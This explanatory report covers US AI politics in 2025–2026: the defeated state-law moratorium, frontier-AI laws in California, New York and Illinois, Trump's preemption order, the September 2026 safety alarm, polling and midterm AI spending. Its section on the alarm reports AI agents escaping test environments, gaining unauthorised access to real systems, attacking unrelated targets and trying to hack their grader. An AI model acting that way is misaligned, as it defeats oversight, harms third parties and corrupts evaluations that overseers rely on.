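This demand was bolder than the six-month pause proposed in 2023, and it came from a wider range of people. It gave Bannon's audience and Rice's admirers a cue from someone they trusted. But signing it required no sacrifice, and no bill came with it. It shows that people across American politics would publicly oppose superintelligence, not that they would work together to pass a law against it.

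### Public opinion, states' rights and lobbying

A survey of 1,022 voters, taken as the House was voting, found that 59 percent opposed putting the moratorium in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50 to 31 percent, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. *Americans oppose the AI regulation moratorium by a 3 to 1 margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reported that 55 percent of a YouGov sample opposed it, 18 percent favoured it and 27 percent were unsure. Both sponsors, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, had campaigned against the moratorium. Still, the YouGov question was plainly worded, asking about legislation that "would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" and mentioning neither children nor technology companies.

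It is harder to show that these opinions changed any votes. Toscano and Bailey themselves write that Americans did not know about the provision when the House passed it. Blackburn cited children, musicians and the lack of a federal law, rather than polls, when she explained her amendment. Greene cited states' rights. Voters may have called their senators, as Davis urged Bannon's viewers to do, but it is unclear how many did or whether the calls persuaded anyone.

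Blackburn's reversal is the best-documented change of position, and accounts of it point to organised pressure. IAPP emphasises the letter from the 130 organisations. Woolf reports that the deal floundered after Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office. Davis told the *Washington Post*, in a remark quoted by Dallas Express, that Google and Meta had the moratorium "in the bag" on Monday morning until his group and Bannon's show intervened. Davis had reason to claim credit, but the timing fits his account. The two explanations are also compatible, since activists could have brought the political threat while the letter supplied the legal argument.

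Federalism explains much of the rest. Republican senators had heard from their governors and attorneys general, and Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some senators valued their states' existing AI rules and worried about the broadband grants. But states' rights cannot be the whole explanation, because Cruz and other Republicans were willing to override the states. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, told the Associated Press that animosity towards Big Tech was "the differentiating factor".

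Public opinion probably mattered in a weaker way. Senators could oppose the moratorium without fearing their voters, and Cruz's remark suggests that many did not want to be seen supporting it. If the polls had shown three-to-one support instead, the industry would surely have cited them. But unpopularity did not stop Republican leaders from reviving preemption that November, when the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) found 57 percent against it and 19 percent in favour, almost the same as in June. So few voters rank AI among their top issues that politicians can defy such a majority at little risk, unless an organised group punishes them for it.

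### One national rule or many state rules

Frazier and Thierer make the most detailed case for the moratorium. Legislators, mostly in the states, introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025. Without the moratorium, a company that sells the same model everywhere would have to follow each state's rules, which would be harder for a start-up than for Google because a start-up has fewer lawyers. Two bills then pending in New York and Illinois would each have imposed their own reporting duties and regular outside audits. They add that consumer protection, product liability and civil rights laws would still have applied to AI during the moratorium.

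Supporters also argued that a slower American industry would help China. Doug Kelly, who leads the Meta-backed American Edge Project, told Axios that "a patchwork of red tape" would bury American innovation and that China would benefit. The argument is persuasive if state laws slow the development of advanced models. Requiring developers to publish a safety plan is unlikely to slow it much, but requiring them to get approval for each model might.

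*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) found little sign of the feared patchwork of state laws. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws on AI, but most were narrow. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child abuse images or other sexual images made without consent, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it. Only Colorado had passed a broad law with heavy duties for developers. Congress can also move fast when one state goes too far. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food had been in force for less than a month when President Obama signed a weaker national law to replace it.

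The two sides also disagree about precedent. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress usually overrides state laws on a technology only when it replaces them with a federal rule. Frazier and Thierer cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which blocked certain state taxes on electronic commerce without creating a federal tax. The act is an exception, but a small one, because states could still pass other laws about the internet, whereas the moratorium would have stopped them from enforcing almost any civil law aimed specifically at AI.

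Blackburn replied that Congress had failed to protect children or copyright. "But you know who has passed it?" she asked on the Senate floor. "The states." This is a strong argument against removing state laws without replacing them, but a weaker one against a good national law, particularly for frontier AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal rules is strongest there, because companies build models for a national market and the federal government has the expertise in national security. Many people who worry about extinction would presumably agree, since a single state can do little about a model trained elsewhere. They disagree with supporters of the moratorium about whether the states should wait for a national law.

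### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. In the new bill, Wiener had replaced liability for catastrophes with disclosure requirements. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and protect employees who raise safety concerns.

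New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, that version would have barred companies from releasing models in the state that posed "unreasonable" risks of deadly or costly incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's and signed the act in December. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which had nearly unanimous support in the legislature.

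| Law | Takes effect | Notable requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Report them within 72 hours, and register with a new state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2027 | Have an independent auditor check compliance with the company's own safety policies |

Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) sets out the law's definitions. A frontier model is trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large developer has annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must occur in one of several ways, such as through expert-level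 help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

Much of this also appeared in Biden's revoked order, which used the same computing threshold and named the same three dangers. Trump ended the federal reporting duty in January 2025, and within a year two of the largest states had enacted a version of it. The ideas of 2023 had therefore survived both the repeal and the drop in news coverage of extinction risk from AI.

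The laws' effect is uncertain. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts New York's fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may never learn what companies have disclosed. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the office announced its first full-time employee only in September 2026. Two months later, Attorney General Letitia James created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

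Some people who are usually wary of regulation have come to support the modest approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Trump's order and the new bills in Congress

Shortly after the 99–1 vote, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that the collapse of Republican support could deter lawmakers from reviving the moratorium anytime soon. The Center for American Progress describes reports on November 17, less than five months after the vote, that House Republican leaders were considering preemption again, this time in the annual defence bill. They failed to get it into the final version.

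Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". He also told the Commerce Department to list problematic laws, and threatened to withhold broadband and other grants from states that had them. The White House said it would leave alone laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the plan depended on winning in court or frightening state legislators.

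Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) found no indication by June that the administration had sued a state or withheld money under Trump's order, and state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. But the White House did pressure Republican lawmakers in Utah, sending them a one-sentence memo that called HB 286, a bill to require frontier AI companies to publish safety plans, "unfixable", according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah poll voters in the Beehive State want AI safeguards*.

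The administration became more active that summer. In July it issued a proposal aimed at state laws such as Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", although Colorado had already repealed that law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August, the Justice Department backed a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to produce fake nude images of real people. A federal judge was then considering whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

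Only Congress can replace the state laws with a national one, and outside reconciliation that takes 60 votes in the Senate. Supporters of preemption therefore need Democratic votes and have begun to offer concessions. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, down from ten, and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft also provides for audits of the leading companies twice a year.

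The draft was a much better offer than the 2025 moratorium, but House Democrats still rejected it within hours. Unions and consumer groups objected to losing state protections, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The members of the 2025 coalition now had a federal standard to argue over, and keeping things as they were could not satisfy them all.

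By mid-September, Senate negotiators were offering more in exchange for preemption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models. The preemption proposed sixteen months earlier had offered nothing in return, and even SB 1047 would not have given California's regulators the power to block a release. Neither draft had become law when New York opened its registration portal on November 10, and companies were still preparing to comply with state laws.

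## The alarm of September 2026

In July 2026, while Congress argued over state laws, OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. The attack was a real example of the danger that had sounded most like science fiction in 2023. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

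The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but the agents' behaviour alarmed specialists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published an investigation in August.

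This was a small-scale loss of control, and it could have become a focusing event. But it took a resignation two months later to make the worry national news.

### A resignation and an essay

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

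Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but did not call it fake. Coxon argued that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

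His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune, compared with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post in 2024. Neither number measures how many Americans read or believed the posts.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, responded to the resignation on X. He wrote that Coxon was right, and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His estimate was a personal judgement, and another expert could reach a very different number from the same evidence. His remark about the plan is harder to dismiss, because he would know whether Anthropic had one.

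Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay that Saturday, September 12. He wrote that two things had changed his mind in recent months. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

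Amodei had not supported a pause in 2023, and he explained why he thought the idea had made little sense then. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from them with the extra time. The models of 2026 could do both, and he thought that even a year or two of further study could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

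1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying it.

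Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not by itself slow anything. Amodei also wrote that pacing would not mean halting training. His proposal was therefore milder than the 2023 pause letter, but it came from the head of a leading AI company, and other chief executives responded favourably.

OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked the government to help with international coordination. Elon Musk also wanted more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). That Monday, Microsoft published a code of conduct for keeping AI under human control. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was the best-known dissenter and considered the risks overblown.

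### Trump's answer and the Sanders–Casar bill

President Trump first responded on Sunday, September 13, when he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). The next day, in a series of social media posts, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also telephoned during an interview with Huang at a technology conference in Los Angeles and assured the audience over the speaker that robots would not be taking over.

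Trump's main argument was that any slowdown would waste an American lead and please only China. Amodei's plan addresses this, since he wanted democratic countries to keep their lead while they slowed down, but it depends on China being far enough behind or honouring an agreement. Trump doubted that the danger was real, so he had no reason to take either chance.

His position was not entirely consistent. In the same posts he said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and ABC News notes that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. By taking credit for restraining Anthropic, he implicitly accepted that AI companies may sometimes need restraint, but he rejected a general rule that would bind them regardless of the president's opinion of them.

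On September 23, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. They defined it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. According to Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026), the bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

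The ban would extend to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify a system's own functions. The Associated Press wrote that the summer's hacks had shown AI agents conspiring to deceive humans, so a strict reading of the deception criterion could cover models that companies had already built. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about AI's medical uses.

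Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the two sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Some people in the technology industry objected to a U.S. pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that other industries do not get to set safety rules according to their own tolerance for risk. The proposal was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but Sanders and Casar had turned a general demand from the previous year's statement on superintelligence into a bill.

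### Are the companies' warnings self-serving?

Some people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger. The simplest version of this suspicion, familiar from 2023, is that the warnings are marketing. Coxon anticipated this and denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt".

Another is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a careful version of this argument. Karpf agreed with Amodei that competition for customers and investors encourages recklessness, and accepted that his concern might be genuine. But Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself, and especially to giving Amodei so much influence over how. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, had reported two consecutive profitable quarters, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

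A leading AI company has a reason to favor an agreed limit on the pace of development, because it keeps its lead if everyone slows down together. Amodei's essay gives some support to the suspicion that this motive plays a part. He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and his second step would have competitors agree to limit their own progress, which would draw antitrust scrutiny in most industries.

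Trump's allies suspected a political plot. David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, has attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation). They linked it to the coming election and to the growing threat from open-source AI, which anyone can download. They presumably meant a threat to companies that charge for access to their models.

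Sacks is right that the safety movement has rich donors, but that does not explain the summer's break-ins, which harmed the companies and happened before the election season reached its height. The accusation of coordination also needs more evidence than several people saying similar things in the same week. Coxon's posts were well known by Wednesday morning, which is enough to explain why others joined in.

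The marketing theory does not explain Hubinger's statement well. A company may benefit from suggesting that its product is dangerously powerful, but it is much less helpful for its head of alignment to write, shortly before a share sale, that the company has no plan for controlling what it is trying to build. The theory also does not explain Coxon's departure well, because someone who leaves the industry does not stand to gain much from its sales.

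Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason to distrust the chief executives. But if the rules would ruin their companies, the executives are not asking for them out of greed. Critics who allege regulatory capture think instead that the rules would make the companies richer. Either theory could be true of a particular rule, but not both.

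The sceptics have financial interests too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down, and technology stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay, partly because investors expected weaker demand for chips. Huang's interest in chip sales and Amodei's in the share sale do not make either man wrong. People can check whether and how agents attacked Hugging Face without deciding who is sincere.

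Karpf's concern still holds after these replies, because even an honest company is a poor judge of its own safety. Amodei's embedded evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, are a partial answer. But they lack a bank supervisor's legal authority, so the company that invited them in can presumably ask them to leave.

### What the September polls found

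Most Americans seem to have held a view similar to Karpf's. In a national poll released on September 30, Quinnipiac University found that 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, as those leaders had warned. Eighty-six percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 percent were opposed.

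Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure to compare with the 73 percent, so its poll does not show whether the alarm raised concern. The nearest older question, a similarly mild one from Monmouth University, found 55 percent worried in January 2023. That included 25 percent who were very worried, compared with 38 percent "very concerned" in Quinnipiac's poll. Concern of this kind has probably grown, but the growth could have come at any time in the three and a half years between the polls.

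Quinnipiac did repeat a question from March, and the answers barely moved. These are percentages of adults.

| AI's effect on day-to-day life | March 2026 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More harm than good | 55 | 53 |
| More good than harm | 34 | 34 |
| No opinion | 11 | 13 |

In the same month that the head of a leading AI company called for a slowdown, Americans were no gloomier about what AI would do to their own lives. The two results are compatible, because Coxon and Amodei were warning about a catastrophe, and someone who uses a chatbot to write difficult emails can believe them and still find the chatbot useful. Americans' outlook on their own lives suggests that the alarm did not become a general dislike of AI.

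YouGov's poll with *The Economist* of September 18–21 asked how serious the risks of AI are, which is closer to the subject of the warnings. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) states its conclusion in the title. This is the best sign that opinion moved in September. It also fits the Quinnipiac result, because people could become more worried about the risks while still expecting large benefits.

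Opinion on the pace of development looks flat, although this comparison is across pollsters. Pew found in February 2026 that 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, and YouGov found the same share in July. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28 and put the share at 64 percent (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). AP-NORC reported no earlier figure of its own. The three pollsters asked slightly different questions, so they could have missed a small change, but a large one would probably have shown. Many of the people Coxon and Amodei might have persuaded already agreed with them that AI was advancing too quickly.

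Other polls are useful mainly for describing opinion at the time. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that Politico found in mid-September that most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which appears to cover the same poll, reports that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. "Terrified" is Landymore's word and a strong one for that answer, since people can see a moderate risk without being terrified or changing what they do.

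More people wanted to slow AI than to stop it. Quinnipiac found that 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, while 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference in a September poll. The public was closer to Amodei's proposal than to the Sanders–Casar bill, which would have imposed a pause first and written the rules afterwards. But respondents were choosing among short phrases, and few had probably compared the two plans.

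The alarm does not seem to have pushed other worries aside, which is what critics of extinction talk feared in 2023. Shortly after a summer in which autonomous agents led the news, Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, and 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent chose autonomous agents doing harm. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high importance to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted the same for protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), mentioned the *Terminator* films but mainly feared self-driving trucks on Interstate 35.

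The alarm did not make AI a leading issue either. Alex Bores, who had lost a race for Congress in New York after becoming a prime target of the AI industry, commissioned a September poll of 1,502 registered voters as he launched a new organisation. Half of them said that AI was moving too fast, but *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last among 13 issues they might care about. The result is more believable because a group that campaigns on AI had no reason to want it. Answers to Gallup's open question were similar, with technology still at 1 percent in September. September gave voters an occasion to act on their worry, and AI still ranked near the bottom. This weakens one reading of the earlier polls, which was that voters were worried but had never had such an occasion.

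### Did opinion begin to split by party?

Political scientists who stress elite cues would expect September to divide the public. Within two weeks of Amodei's essay, a Republican president had called the danger a hoax and blamed Democrats for stoking the panic, and two leading progressives had proposed to ban superintelligence. Among possible Democratic candidates for president, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Newsom ordered faster work on a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

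The table sets polls from July beside polls from September. Figures are percentages.

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, July | 85 | 84 | 1 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, July | 68 | 56 | 12 |
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI | *Trump and AI*, September 15–16 | 80 | 73 | 7 |
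| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 18–21 | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 76 | 54 | 22 |

The gaps between the parties are larger in the later polls, but the questions also changed. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) counted anyone who saw at least some risk. That was nearly everyone, so the parties had little room to differ. YouGov's September question counted only people who thought the risks were very serious, and the gap was 24 points. Strong concern already divided the parties by a similar margin in March, before Trump had called anything about AI a hoax. Quinnipiac found then that 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned about AI, a gap of 21 points.

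The two questions about speed are the most alike. Between July and September, the partisan gap on them grew from 12 to 22 points, mostly because Democrats went from 68 to 76 percent, while Republicans went from 56 to 54. If the change is real, Democrats became more worried, perhaps because of the warnings themselves and perhaps because a president they dislike had dismissed them, while Trump did not persuade Republicans to relax. But YouGov and AP-NORC recruit respondents and word the question differently, which could account for several points on its own.

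The best evidence on how Republicans reacted comes from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters taken just after the hoax posts. Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, while 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent were not sure. Among Democrats, 86 percent disapproved of his handling of AI and 10 percent were not sure. Most Democrats had formed a view of Trump's AI policy, as they have of most things he does, while many Republicans were waiting to form one or had not been paying attention.

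The undecided Republicans could adopt Trump's view once they have heard it often enough, or they could disagree with him on this one issue, as the 73 percent of Republicans who put safety first already seem to. They were also getting cues from the right to take the danger seriously. Musk wanted oversight, and Steve Bannon attended the same AI conference as Sanders the week before the bill appeared.

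Democratic leaders had not won the public's trust on AI either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither, even though only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of it. About half the people in each party thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders, was frustrated with Trump for refusing to regulate the companies. She did not expect Democrats to do better, though she said they might "tout it".

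The parties disagreed more clearly about the reasons for a policy than about the danger. Republicans were more likely to think it important to compete with China and grow the economy, while Democrats were more likely to think it important to limit environmental harm. Similar shares of both wanted AI to remain under human control. A bill that required only human control could attract voters from both parties, but writing any real bill also means deciding how much growth or competitive advantage to give up.

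### After September

Pollsters finished all of these surveys by the end of September, while the warnings were still fresh, so the results cannot show whether concern held or fell over the autumn. To find out, pollsters would have to repeat the same questions, especially Quinnipiac's on human survival and YouGov's on how serious the risks are. The reach of Coxon's posts cannot show this either, because the figure covers only one night.

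The priority voters give AI is easier to judge, because it never rose. AI ranked last of 13 issues in Bores's poll and was not among Gallup's leading issues just before the midterms. In this respect the alarm looks more like 2023 than like the stage of alarmed discovery in Downs's cycle.

The first lasting effects were inside companies and state governments. Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators, and Newsom's order applied to a law that California had already passed, so unlike the Sanders–Casar bill, it did not depend on Congress. In November, a sequel to the original essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken towards them voluntarily.

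## The 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections on November 3, 2026, eight weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the win partly to anger over AI data centres. It is harder to tell whether the warnings about superintelligence had any effect, because a voter can oppose a data centre without having an opinion on superintelligence.

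### The two networks and their donors

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts all spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

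*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of it went to elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic's donation frees other donors to give to the super PACs instead of the nonprofit.

Headlines after the election often used a much larger figure, $250 million, which combines AI and cryptocurrency money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of that to the crypto industry, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Crypto groups spent $64 million in Ohio alone trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. That defeat dominates any combined tally of the results, though it had little to do with AI policy.

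*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that groups that favour the AI industry spent more on Republicans ($18.5 million) than on Democrats ($11 million). Groups sceptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. These figures leave out nonprofits that can hide their donors. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported in August that both sides also spent on state elections.

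### Alex Bores in New York

Most of the AI money went into primaries. The two networks spent $50.7 million on them, according to Sledge, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Stan gives slightly higher figures for Bores's race, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores finished second in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, behind Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

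Leading the Future's target, Bores, lost to another candidate who wanted AI to be safer. The primary therefore shows little about how New York Democrats feel about regulation, since both of the top two candidates favoured AI safety. It is also weak evidence that money wins elections, because Bores had almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him.

The campaign may have mattered more as a warning to other politicians. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill now knows that it could bring millions of dollars in attacks. Public First may spend even more in reply, but Bores lost despite such support.

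### Darline Graham in South Carolina

Among candidates in competitive general elections, Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, received the most support from pro-industry groups. Stan reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing her. Rouhandeh, using third-quarter filings, put the support from pro-industry groups at $4.5 million, more than three times what any other candidate had received.

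AI was already an issue in the Republican special primary. *Energy politics prominent in big South Carolina Senate primary* (Portuondo, 2026) described challengers using the issue of AI infrastructure to undercut their rivals in August. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, then built much of her campaign around the nickname "Data Center Darline".

The Andrews campaign's website, *Data Center Darline* (2026), quoted Graham as saying "We have to have data centers". It attacked her for supporting a bill with nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for data centres, and warned of higher electricity and water bills. It also pointed to a $3 billion project in Spartanburg, where residents had gone to court because they thought officials had denied them a proper public review. The site urged voters to "follow the money" and named Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as donors to a super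 PAC helping Graham. So Leading the Future's spending also gave Andrews something to campaign against.

Andrews won, but the AI groups weren't the only outsiders in the race. A Republican super PAC put in $5 million, according to CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million into Darline Graham's South Carolina Senate*, and President Trump attacked Andrews, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of the AI money or of the attacks on data centres. WSOC TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews’ victory in South Carolina* (2026) reports, though, that the candidates' positions on data centres mattered personally to some voters.

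### Safe seats and competitive seats

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Backing a near-certain winner lets a group add a victory to its record and may earn it some gratitude. White found that candidates backed by AI and crypto super PACs won all the safe races, but that most of the groups' money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

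Backing favourites can inflate a group's win rate. A spokesman for the crypto network Fairshake claimed a success rate of roughly 92 percent. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The table shows only AI money in six notable House and Senate races. The amounts come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger regulation.

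| Race | AI money | Outcome in November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Marques lost |
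| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |

A Republican lost in every row, regardless of which side of the AI dispute had spent the money. Public First won in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican, and lost in Alabama, where it supported one. Party explains these results better than AI policy does. There were exceptions, such as Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a Republican who kept his Senate seat after Public First spent $263,000 to help him in his primary.

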